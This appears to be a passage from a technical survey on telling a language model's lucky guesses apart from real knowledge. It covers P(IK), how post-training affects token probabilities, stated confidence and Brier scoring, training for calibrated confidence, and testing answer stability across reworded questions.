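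A predictor like this might only be learning which questions are hard for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models trained on different text. On questions that only the first model could answer, its average P(IK) was 0.463 and the second model's was 0.409. On questions that only the second could answer, the averages were 0.408 and 0.477. The scores contain some information about the particular model, but the differences are small. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found something similar when predicting correctness early in a model's reasoning. Once the baseline accounted for question difficulty, the model's hidden states added little to predictions across questions, though they still helped to distinguish between two answers to the same question.

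P(IK) can also be high because the question is easy to guess. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. A number picked at random is composite about three times in four, so a perfect predictor would give a P(IK) of about 0.75 to a model that was only guessing.

Later papers use the name P(IK) for different things. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) uses it for a small classifier trained on the hidden state at the end of the prompt, with the model itself left unchanged. The paper's own method, which also uses a blank image for comparison, outperformed this version of P(IK) in models that answer questions about images. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) uses P(IK) for the measured share of 20 samples that match the correct answer, rather than for a prediction.

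### What post-training does to the numbers

Post-training tends to concentrate probability on fewer tokens. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) converted average token entropy into an effective number of plausible next tokens. Post-trained models had between a fifth and a half as many as their base models, and at the start of an answer the number could fall from 12 to 1.2. This narrowing partly reflects style, since giving a base model a short opening typical of a post-trained one also reduced its number of plausible next tokens.

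Post-training makes high probabilities less informative. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested several base models and their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual queries. The base models made only 38 to 104 high-confidence errors each. In Mistral-Nemo-12B, post-training raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.017 to 0.264. The post-trained models often gave probabilities of 0.95 or more to invented answers, especially about less popular subjects. Correct guesses about such subjects would presumably get similarly high probabilities, so a lucky guess could easily be mistaken for knowledge.

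Rescaling the probabilities can partly restore calibration. Kadavath and colleagues briefly examined models trained with human feedback and found them badly miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. They warned that more intensive training might cause distortions that a single temperature can't correct. A temperature of 2.5 turns a split of 95% to 5% into 76% to 24%. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) has since found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers worsens overconfidence. Where the base model is available, it may serve as a reference, and *BaseCal* (2026) uses signals from it to recalibrate the post-trained version.

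Researchers disagree about whether imitating example responses, the mildest form of post-training, harms calibration. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that instruction-tuned models were visibly overconfident on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Nakkiran and colleagues, who measured confidence in the meaning of an answer, found that imitation alone did little harm. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) even used imitation to restore calibration in a model that had gone through reinforcement learning. The training data may explain part of the difference, because that last study trained and tested its model on the same kinds of task.

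Huang and colleagues used label smoothing to reduce the problem, training the model to put slightly less than full probability on each token of the example response. In one case, this cut the calibration error of Mistral-7B on MMLU from 0.096 to 0.028 with almost no change in accuracy. Because label smoothing is part of training, someone checking a finished model can't apply it.

### When the model reasons first

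If a model reasons before it answers, the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning as well as the question. In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the MMLU questions twice, once asking for only a letter and once asking for step-by-step reasoning first. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen option in every model, and the increase was larger when that option was wrong.

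Accuracy rose as well, so they separately analyzed just the questions on which a model chose the same option both times. On these questions, the models became more confident, and calibration error increased for all seven, from 0.06 to 0.21 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 in GPT-4o.

In one example, the model had to choose which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Its reasoning described all four as symptoms, including bradycardia, a slow heartbeat. It then correctly chose bradycardia, with a probability about 10 percentage points higher than when it had answered directly, even though the reasoning did not support that answer. The probabilities are still somewhat informative. In another example, the final probability was 94% after a coherent but wrong argument and more than 99% after correct reasoning.

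Models can also settle on an answer long before they finish reasoning. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) tracked the leading option as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts images and text, worked through multiple-choice questions. In 33.8% of its errors, the wrong option was leading by the midpoint of the reasoning and stayed in the lead.

For a reasoning model, the checker should therefore resample the whole response, not only the last token. Suppose six of ten attempts end in B and four in C, with a probability of 0.98 on the final answer in each attempt. The last token of any one attempt suggests near-certainty, but only 60% of the attempts agree on B. A model's stated confidence may behave differently. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, found that it was better calibrated in reasoning models than in comparable models without reasoning in 33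 of 36 settings.

### Getting the probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can read the full probability distribution at every token. Commercial services decide what to reveal, and this can vary between models from the same company. Fu and colleagues obtained probabilities for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but OpenAI's newer models may not provide them. The documentation for the exact model should say whether they are available, usually under the term "logprobs", short for log probabilities.

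The probabilities of the chosen tokens are enough to score the whole answer, but the gap between the top two tokens also requires the runner-up's probability, and token entropy requires those of many more alternatives. The reported probabilities may be from before or after the temperature setting is applied. A service that hides the model's reasoning may return probabilities only for the visible answer, and these are the most likely to be inflated.

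A checker that can't read the model's probabilities can approximate P(True) by asking the true-or-false question repeatedly at temperature 1 and calculating the share of "true" answers. Twenty replies give a score in steps of 5%, but this takes more calls than reading the probabilities would.

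## Asking the model how sure it is

Even when a service hides a model's token probabilities, the model's words can express confidence. A model may hedge unasked, with phrases such as "I think" or "possibly", and it may give a confidence figure when someone requests one. A model that rarely hedges can still give useful figures, so a checker should judge hedging and requested figures separately.

### Hedging that nobody asked for

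In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models hedge when they have to guess. For each of 142 factual questions, they wrote a second version that left out the detail identifying its subject. A question about Geronimo's tribe, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The correct answer stayed the same, but a model now had to guess who the chief was. Five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, answered both versions at temperature zero.

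The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on about a third of the shortened questions. When they did answer, their error rate rose from 39.1% on the full questions to 52.0% on the shortened ones. The table shows how often they hedged.

| Version of the question | Correct answers with a hedge | Wrong answers with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 8.2% | 22.3% |
| Shortened | 16.4% | 27.3% |
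| Both together | 11.1% | 24.7% |

Overall, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, and hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. A hedge is still a reason to look more closely, since 64% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40% of unhedged ones.

On the shortened questions, the models hedged on 16.4% of their correct answers and 27.3% of their wrong ones. If every answer had been a pure guess, the two rates should have been about equal, because nothing would distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. The gap may exist because some shortened questions still narrowed down the answer.

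Comparing correct answers to the two versions is more useful for finding lucky guesses. The models hedged on 8.2% of correct answers to the full questions and 16.4% of correct answers to the shortened ones, where they had to guess the subject. So they hedged more when guessing, but 84% of these probably lucky answers had no hedge. For a signal that is either present or absent, the AUROC is one half plus half the difference between the two rates, so hedging would separate the two groups of correct answers with an AUROC of about 0.54. This is only a rough test of knowledge against luck, since some correct answers to the full questions were guesses too.

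The exact rates depend on what counts as a hedge. Sadi and colleagues put words such as "likely" in the same category as plain statements, so "unhedged" includes some weak hedges. Their two raters agreed only moderately at first, but completely after they reread the definitions and rescored the answers. A stricter coding is unlikely to change how rarely the models disclosed a guess. Only 27 of their 471 answers to shortened questions named the subject they had assumed or mentioned that something was missing. The researchers turned reasoning off or set it to the lowest level, and models that reason at length may hedge differently.

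### How to ask for a figure

A request for a figure should make clear which answer it refers to and what the numbers mean. For a question with four options, a checker could open a new conversation, paste in the question and the answer, and add:

> Give the probability that the proposed answer is correct, as a whole number from 0 to 100. Use 100 only if you are certain. A blind guess among the four options has a probability of 25. Reply with the number alone.

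For an open question, the checker should leave the sentence about a blind guess out of the prompt, because the chance of guessing right is usually unknown. The model's stated confidence is sampled, so asking again may produce a different figure. Averaging several figures gives a steadier estimate.

The choice of scale affects how well a model's stated confidence can rank its answers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B to report its confidence in several formats. On math tests, the AUROC for right against wrong answers was 0.736 with the labels "low", "medium" and "high", 0.790 with whole numbers from 0 to 9, and 0.818 with probabilities. Three labels leave many answers tied. A model without this training may gain less from a fine scale if it uses only a few of the available numbers.

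A model's stated confidence means something different before and after it answers. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) point out in *CALIBER* that confidence stated beforehand can depend only on the question, while confidence stated afterwards can also take account of the reasoning and the answer. Suppose a model gets a date right in three attempts out of ten. Before it answers, it should report 30%. Afterwards, it might reasonably report 60% for the right date and 15% for a wrong one, if it can partly recognize the right date.

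If the checker knows that the date is right, the earlier figure is more relevant to whether the model guessed it, for the same reason that P(IK) is. If nobody has verified the date, the later figure is the better guide to whether it's right. The prompt above elicits the later figure.

A third choice is whether to ask in the same conversation. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tests this by presenting the same answer as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. For multiple-choice questions, it presents each of the four options in turn, so both framings cover the same right and wrong answers. The table shows how many percentage points higher the confidence was when the answer appeared to be the model's own. The first four rows are averages over six open-weight models.

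| Test | P(True) | Stated percentage | Verbal label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU with options | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| MMLU without options | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| GSM8K | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.2 on MMLU with options | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

Moving the answer into the user's message improved calibration but did not remove the overconfidence. Since only one of four options can be right, the model's confidence in all four should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers asked, the average total was between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user.

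Better calibration doesn't guarantee better ranking. A fresh conversation also removes the model's earlier reasoning, which may have led the model to a wrong answer but may also show where it had difficulty. A checker with some questions whose answers are verified can try asking in both the original conversation and a fresh one, then keep the method that works better.

### How the Brier score rewards honesty

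The Brier score measures how well a model's stated probabilities match its results. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.28 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
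| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.28 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.24 + 0.1225 = 0.3625 |

The honest figure has the lowest average penalty. In general, if the true chance is q and the stated figure is p, the average penalty is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term depends only on the true chance, and the second is zero only when p equals q. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

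Squaring the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome is essential because the plain gap would reward exaggeration. Without squaring, a model with a 60% chance of being right would receive an average penalty of 0.48 if it stated 60%, but only 0.40 if it stated 100%.

The Brier score measures stated confidence against correctness, so it can penalize honest uncertainty about a lucky guess. A blind guesser among four options who honestly states 25% confidence receives a penalty of 0.5625 when the guess is right and 0.0625 when it is wrong. Someone checking for lucky guesses wants to see low confidence on the right answer, but that is the case with the larger penalty. Honest confidence minimizes the penalty only on average, across both right and wrong answers.

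### What recent models report

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Brier score to compare 15 commercial models. Its benchmark, ConfidenceBench, has 200 unpublished four-option questions, 50 each on spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known texts, and facts the models could not know. Each model answered every question three times at temperature 1, giving its answer and confidence in the same reply. A human volunteer with internet access had one minute per question.

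The last column of the table shows the score that each would have received by stating its overall accuracy on every question.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score with a constant figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

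The two leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, have the same Brier score, but Gemini's is partly due to answering more questions correctly. Claude's confidence figures improved much more on using the same figure for every answer, so they did more to distinguish one answer from another. Flash-Lite's figures were worse than a constant, and nearly all of them were either close to 25 or between 80 and 100.

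Five of the 15 models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the average for a blind guesser who always states 25% confidence. This comparison is harsher than it looks, because such a guesser gets a good Brier score without giving useful answers. Claude Opus 4.1 was one of the five, even though its stated confidences were more informative than a constant.

The unknowable questions come closer to testing for luck. One asks for the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A correct answer to such a question is almost certainly a lucky guess, and the stronger models' stated confidence was usually about 25%, which would have flagged the answer as a guess.

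The models were right more often than one time in four, so ffrench-Constant and colleagues count these figures as underconfident. Some options may have been more plausible than others. A question about a kiosk obviously can't be answered from memory, and models may be much worse at detecting that they are guessing when the question is about a fact they might have learned. Flash-Lite, for example, was severely overconfident when asked for specific words from famous books.

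Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model answered 41 questions three times each about a collection of invented financial documents and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The models either received only the documents that contained the answer or had to find them among many irrelevant ones. The table shows the results for the harder condition, with the irrelevant documents included.

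| Stated confidence | Fable 5: answers | Fable 5: share correct | GPT-5.6 Sol: answers | GPT-5.6 Sol: share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–59 | 6 | 17% | 0 | – |
| 60–79 | 5 | 100% | 2 | 0% |
| 80–89 | 26 | 65% | 3 | 33% |
| 90–100 | 81 | 89% | 118 | 81% |

If all answers in a band count as tied, these figures give an AUROC of about 0.70 for Fable 5 and 0.57 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the easier condition, GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90 or more for all 123 of its answers, averaging 98.5. Of those answers, 83% were right, and flagging everything below 90 would have caught none of the 21 errors.

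Such bunched scores can't rank answers well because most comparisons between a right and a wrong answer end in a tie or depend on a difference of a point or two. Rescaling the scores doesn't improve the ranking. For example, subtracting 16 points from each of those 123 scores would bring the average close to the true accuracy but leave the order unchanged. Small differences within the top band might contain some information, but a checker would need many verified answers to find out whether answers scored 99 are correct more often than those scored 97.

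The exact accuracies are uncertain because the automatic grader sometimes rejected a correct answer for its format, such as a date written in an unexpected way. Across all six models, 72% of wrong answers in the harder condition had a stated confidence of at least 80. A provisional rescoring lowered this to about 50%. The questions also tested how well the models found and combined documents, so the results may not apply to facts that a model recalls from training.

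### Training for honest figures

Developers can use the Brier score as a training reward. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) had a model state its confidence p, then gave it a reward of 2p − p² for a correct answer and −p² for a wrong one. This equals one point for a correct answer or zero for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty.

If the model has a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% earns an average of 0.09, while stating 90% loses an average of 0.27. Without the point for correctness, the model could earn the best possible reward by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0%.

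The training barely changed accuracy, which went from 34.5% to 35.8%, but it cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.383 to 0.049. Before training, the model stated more than 70% confidence in 88.6% of its wrong answers. Afterwards, it did so for 3.9%.

Other studies found that a smaller gap did not always mean better ranking. Wang, Luo and colleagues examined the confidence figures that three small models gave before any such training. Fewer than 5% of the figures were below 50%, and they clustered near the top even when the answers were wrong.

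Reinforcement learning has trouble correcting this because it rewards a model for its own sampled responses, so the model learns only from figures it writes. The researchers prove that each training step changes a figure's score by at most an amount proportional to the figure's current probability. If a model states 95% on almost every attempt and 40% on one attempt in a hundred, training will be slow to favor 40%, even when that is the accurate figure. In one run with Qwen3-8B, calibration improved but AUROC did not. The trained model was 39.1% less accurate on the harder of two math tests, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

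To fix this, they first train the model on examples, before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence, which is the average of the model's success rate on that question and the response's own correctness, counted as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. On a question the model gets right 30% of the time, a correct answer gets a target of 65% and a wrong one 15%. A correct answer to a question it always gets right gets 100%. A lucky answer therefore gets a lower target than a known one, whereas both would get the same target if it were based on correctness alone. The examples are also spread evenly across the whole range of targets, so that the model learns to use low figures.

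They tried this stage with five methods of reinforcement learning, all trained on math. The table averages the results over the five methods.

| | AUROC, math | Calibration error, math | AUROC, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.781 | 0.183 | 0.673 | 0.319 |
| Extra stage, then reinforcement learning | 0.847 | 0.132 | 0.704 | 0.181 |

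The other tests covered trivia, reading and general reasoning. Calibration improved a great deal on these tests, but the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones transferred only weakly. The extra stage on its own lowered the AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612, while almost halving the calibration error.

Finlay and colleagues had a similar experience when they trained two models, of 7 and 30 billion parameters, to state their confidence both before and after answering. The reward compared the confidence stated before answering with the share of attempts at the question that succeeded, and the confidence stated afterward with whether that particular answer was correct.

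On math problems like those used in training, the 7-billion-parameter model's calibration error fell from 0.208 to 0.028 and its AUROC rose from 0.644 to 0.806. On GPQA-Diamond, the calibration error fell from 0.419 to 0.093, but the AUROC stayed at about 0.58. On SimpleQA, where the model got only 5% of the questions right, the calibration error was 0.296, so its stated confidence was still far too high.

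With another method in the comparison, the 30-billion-parameter model had a calibration error of just 0.023 on the math problems but an AUROC of 0.508, apparently because it had learned to state roughly its average accuracy every time.

Finlay and colleagues evaluated only the confidence that models stated after answering, so their results don't show how well the confidence stated before answering would help find lucky guesses. But swapping the two targets made calibration worse on all three unfamiliar tests, so models seem to benefit from learning the two kinds of confidence separately.

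### Whether the figures reflect anything inside the model

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that the confidence figure a model states is more than an imitation of how people talk about confidence. If it were only imitation, the figure would have little connection with the processes that produce the model's answers.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 SimpleQA questions with four options each. They recorded the probability of each chosen option, rescaled to improve its calibration, and separately asked the models how confident they were. Then they repeated the questions with a fifth option that let the model abstain.

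Low stated confidence predicted abstention in all four models, even after the analysis controlled for the option probabilities. Stated confidence was only loosely related to those probabilities, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4, so it contained information about the models' later behavior that the probabilities did not. But it was worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

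To test for a causal link, the researchers altered the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B as it answered. They computed the average difference between its hidden states on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted a multiple of that difference. The abstention rate was 28.2% without intervention, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

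This is good evidence that something inside the model controls whether it abstains, but weaker evidence about stated confidence. The researchers defined high and low confidence by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of abstaining. Their intervention may therefore have changed the model's general readiness to answer rather than its assessment of a particular fact.

In a separate analysis, Gemma's hidden states just before it answered accounted for 39% of the variation in its stated confidence and 58% of the variation in the rescaled probabilities. But they predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.59. A confidence figure can therefore reflect an internal signal accurately and still be a poor predictor of correctness if the signal is weak.

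*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* describes a related test in which Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions, stated its confidence in each answer, and later judged whether the answer was correct. The stated confidence predicted correctness about as well as token probabilities did, with an AUROC of 0.74 compared with 0.76.

Stated confidence predicted which wrong answers the model would later reject with an AUROC of 0.737, while token probabilities did no better than chance, at 0.481. A probe that read the hidden state just after the answer did better than both, at 0.958. Stated confidence therefore seems to capture only part of the model's internal assessment.

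Guo and colleagues examined the model's hidden states before and after training, at the point where it wrote its confidence figure. Before training, the hidden states pointed strongly towards a high figure whether the answer was right or wrong. Afterwards, many wrong answers led to low figures. The researchers conclude that training mostly sharpened an existing signal. Accuracy changed little, which is consistent with this, but the model may also have learned some new cues.

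An internal assessment can still be wrong or too generous. In the TriviaQA test, Gemma endorsed 68% of its wrong answers and 98% of its correct ones. Any lucky guesses were among the correct answers, of which it rejected only 2%. If one correct answer in 20 was lucky, Gemma rejected at most two in five of the lucky guesses, even if it never rejected an answer it knew.

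## Rewording the question

Resampling, token probabilities and stated confidence all test a model on a single wording of the question. Suppose a model has seen "In what year did the bridge open?" in a published quiz. It answers "1887" to that exact wording 95% of the time, but to other wordings only 20% of the time. Ten samples from the original prompt will all be "1887" about 60% of the time, which looks like knowledge. Across ten rewordings, "1887" would come up about twice.

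Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) introduced the best-known early test of this kind in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. Their dataset, ParaRel, has 328 sentence patterns for 38 types of fact, such as "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on". They tested BERT and similar models, which fill in a blank instead of continuing a text, and let them choose only from a list of suitable answers. BERT-large was right 48% of the time with one standard pattern per type of fact. It got 66% of the facts right with at least one pattern, but only 30% with every pattern.

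They also scored a baseline that always gives the most common answer for each type of fact. It was perfectly consistent across wordings and right 23% of the time, but its correct answers were all lucky guesses. Rewording a question can therefore expose an answer that depends on the phrasing, but not a guess that the model repeats for every wording.

### Writing and checking the rewordings

The procedure below mostly follows Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*.

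1. Write more paraphrases than needed, since some will fail the checks. A language model can write them if each prompt asks for one kind of change, such as reordering the clauses, using synonyms or switching to a casual tone.
2. Discard near-copies. Count the words that a paraphrase shares with the original, divide by the length of the shorter text, and keep only paraphrases that score below 0.8.
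3. Check that each paraphrase asks for exactly the same information. Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini judge whether the two questions were interchangeable, then required an entailment model to confirm that each implied the other.
4. Put each surviving paraphrase to the model in a fresh conversation at temperature zero.
5. Compute paraphrase stability, the share of the paraphrases that receive the answer being checked.

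"In which year did the bridge open?" shares six of its seven words with the original question, so it scores 0.86 and step 2 removes it. "When was the bridge completed?" passes that step but can have a different answer, because a bridge may be completed in 1886 and open in 1887. A model that knows both dates would give two different answers, and the checker would misclassify its knowledge as luck. Adding a detail causes a similar problem. A bridge that opened to trains must have opened, but a bridge that opened did not necessarily open to trains, so a check in only one direction could accept "In what year did the bridge open to trains?"

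The question must also have only one correct answer. Greece borders both Albania and Bulgaria, so a model that names a different neighbor each time has made no mistake. Elazar and colleagues measured consistency only for types of fact with one correct answer. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) uses a revised version of ParaRel and keeps that restriction.

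Temperature zero removes the random draws, so any change in the answer comes from the wording. But it also hides how close the top answers were. If "1887" leads "1889" by 51% to 49%, a trivial rewording can reverse the order, while a lead of 95% to 5% will hold under most rewordings. If compute allows, a checker should also draw several samples for each wording at a nonzero temperature, to distinguish a near-tie from an answer that depends on particular words.

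Automatic checks miss some faulty paraphrases. Human annotators judged about 1,250 of the pairs that Faghih and colleagues used, and agreed with the automatic verdict on 98% of the TruthfulQA pairs but only 92% of the GSM8K pairs. At an error rate of nearly 8%, a set of eight paraphrases has almost an even chance of containing at least one that is faulty.

Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with GPT-5 as an additional judge. The share of questions on which a model's usual result differed from its original one fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1, from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, and only from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama-3-8B. They conclude that their findings don't depend on how strict the checks are. That is true of the weaker models, but faulty paraphrases may have caused a third to a half of the little instability seen in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini.

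### How often correct answers change

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two sets of math problems, GSM8K and MATH-500. Rewording usually changed a model's average accuracy by no more than five percentage points, and never by more than 7.3. But on up to 23% of the questions, the most common result across the rewordings differed from the result for the original wording.

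Average accuracy can stay the same because gains cancel losses. GPT-4.1 answered 398 of 1,040 SimpleQA questions correctly in their original wording. Its flip rates imply that about 45 of those answers were no longer correct under most rewordings, while about 46 other questions became correct. Overall accuracy rose by 0.1 points.

The 23% figure includes changes that have no bearing on lucky guesses, because results on the factual questions could be correct, wrong or "not attempted". Qwen-3 1.7B's result changed on 89 of 385 TruthfulQA questions. By the same kind of calculation, about half of those changes were between a wrong answer and no answer.

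The flip rate for correct answers is more useful here. It is the share of originally correct answers where the most common result across the rewordings was not correct.

| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.3% | 5.8% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 16.6% | 7.5% | 2.2% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.9% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 6.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 41.5% | 13.2% | 6.9% | 21.5% |
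| Llama-3-8B | 32.4% | 21.1% | 10.9% | 26.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.0% | 26.9% | 6.9% | 18.5% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 40.0% | 16.4% | 4.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | – | 27.1% | 16.0% | 23.7% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 72.7% | 33.8% | 7.9% | 10.1% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 47.1% | 14.6% | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 61.3% | 9.4% | 3.5% | 4.3% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 48.0% | 7.8% | 2.5% | 5.2% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 32.6% | 10.7% | 3.2% | 4.4% |

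Some of the SimpleQA flip rates are based on very few correct answers. Qwen-3 1.7B got 11 questions right, of which eight flipped, and Qwen-2.5 7B got five right, of which two flipped. Qwen-3 0.6B got none right, so it has no flip rate. Even so, every other model had its highest flip rate on SimpleQA. SimpleQA asks about obscure facts, and these models usually answered incorrectly, so one would expect more of their correct answers there to be lucky.

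A flip can be a refusal rather than a wrong answer. GPT-4o did not attempt 56% of the SimpleQA questions in their original wording, and "not attempted" was the most common result across the rewordings for 66% of them. Its share of wrong answers fell over the same comparison, so many of its flips were probably refusals. A refusal shows that the model is unsure enough to abstain when the question is reworded, but it may still have been able to answer correctly.

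Letting the Qwen-3 models reason at length before answering reduced flips on TruthfulQA, from 10.7% to 4.4% in the 32-billion-parameter model. On SimpleQA, the same model's flip rate rose from 32.6% to 40.6%, but each condition had only 30 to 40 correct answers, so the difference could be due to chance.

Faghih and colleagues point out that rewording also turns incorrect answers into correct ones. Memorization of the test questions therefore can't be the whole explanation, since it should mostly produce changes from correct to incorrect. It may still contribute on GSM8K, where average accuracy across wordings fell for all 13 models, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. Faulty paraphrases could also explain that drop, since GSM8K had the lowest agreement with human judges.

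### Best-case and strict accuracy

Faghih and colleagues also report two more extreme measures. Best-case accuracy counts a question as correct if the model gets it right in at least one wording, and strict accuracy counts it only if the model gets it right in every wording.

| Model | Test | Strict | Original wording | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | SimpleQA | 25.0% | 38.3% | 49.2% |
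| GPT-4o | SimpleQA | 7.6% | 19.8% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | TruthfulQA | 58.5% | 76.3% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o | TruthfulQA | 40.2% | 56.6% | 72.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | TruthfulQA | 13.1% | 28.8% | 51.0% |

The strict figures for the math problems are unreliable. For example, the figure for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K is 70.0% in one of the paper's tables and 87.2% in another.

The number of correct answers that look lucky depends heavily on the rule used. On SimpleQA, 11% of GPT-4.1's correct answers failed under most rewordings, but about 35% failed under at least one. A model that knew every answer would also fail at least one rewording about 35% of the time if it had an independent 1-in-20 chance of a slip on each of eight rewordings. The majority rule is therefore the better guide to luck, and a single failure is a reason to examine the wording that caused it.

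Faghih and colleagues interpret the gap between original and best-case accuracy as knowledge the model has but fails to retrieve. They argue that a free-form question has too many possible answers for a model to hit the right one by chance. Asked for the capital of France, a random guesser would have thousands of cities to choose from. But a model usually favors plausible answers when it guesses, and with enough wordings even a guess that is unlikely to be right will often succeed at least once.

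Their attempt to recover this supposed knowledge supports both views. When they asked models to write several paraphrases of a SimpleQA question before answering it, six of the seven gave more correct answers.

| Model | Correct, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Not attempted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% |
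| Qwen-3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% |

GPT-4.1's gain looks like better recall, because its wrong answers hardly increased. GPT-3.5 attempted 32 more questions per hundred and got only three more right, so its gain could come entirely from guessing more often.

### When a rewording recovers the right answer

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use rewording to sort wrong answers. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and tried up to 30 paraphrases of each question, several instructions and five decoding settings, four of which sampled at random. If the original answer was wrong but any of these variations produced the right one, they called the error a "semantic illusion" and concluded that the model had access to the knowledge. If none did and the model never expressed uncertainty, they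 called it a "confabulation". Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" to mean almost the opposite, a wrong answer that changes arbitrarily, so "recoverable" and "persistent" are clearer names for the two kinds of error.

With ten paraphrases, 62% of the errors were recoverable, 36% were persistent, and in the other 2% the model never answered correctly but expressed uncertainty at least once. Kim and colleagues then added an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know". The recoverable share hardly changed, at 64%, but the persistent share fell to 4% and the uncertain share rose to 32%. So the model would express uncertainty on most of the errors that no rewording corrected, if the prompt allowed it.

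Labels based on about ten paraphrases agreed well with those based on all 30, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) Kim and colleagues therefore recommend about ten paraphrases, answered at or near temperature zero. To check that the paraphrases did not give away the answer, they measured whether each one made the correct answer more probable than the original question did. On average, the probability barely changed for either recoverable or persistent errors.

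But a stable label can still be misinterpreted. Among recoverable errors, the median share of paraphrases that produced the right answer was 0.17 for Gemma and 0.13 for Llama, or about five and four out of 30. Whether this indicates knowledge depends on how easy the answer is to guess. If each guess has a 5% chance of being right, the probability of at least five right answers in 30 independent tries is less than 2%, but it rises to 58% if each guess is among six equally likely answers. Half of the recoverable errors were at or below these medians, and some may have had only one right answer.

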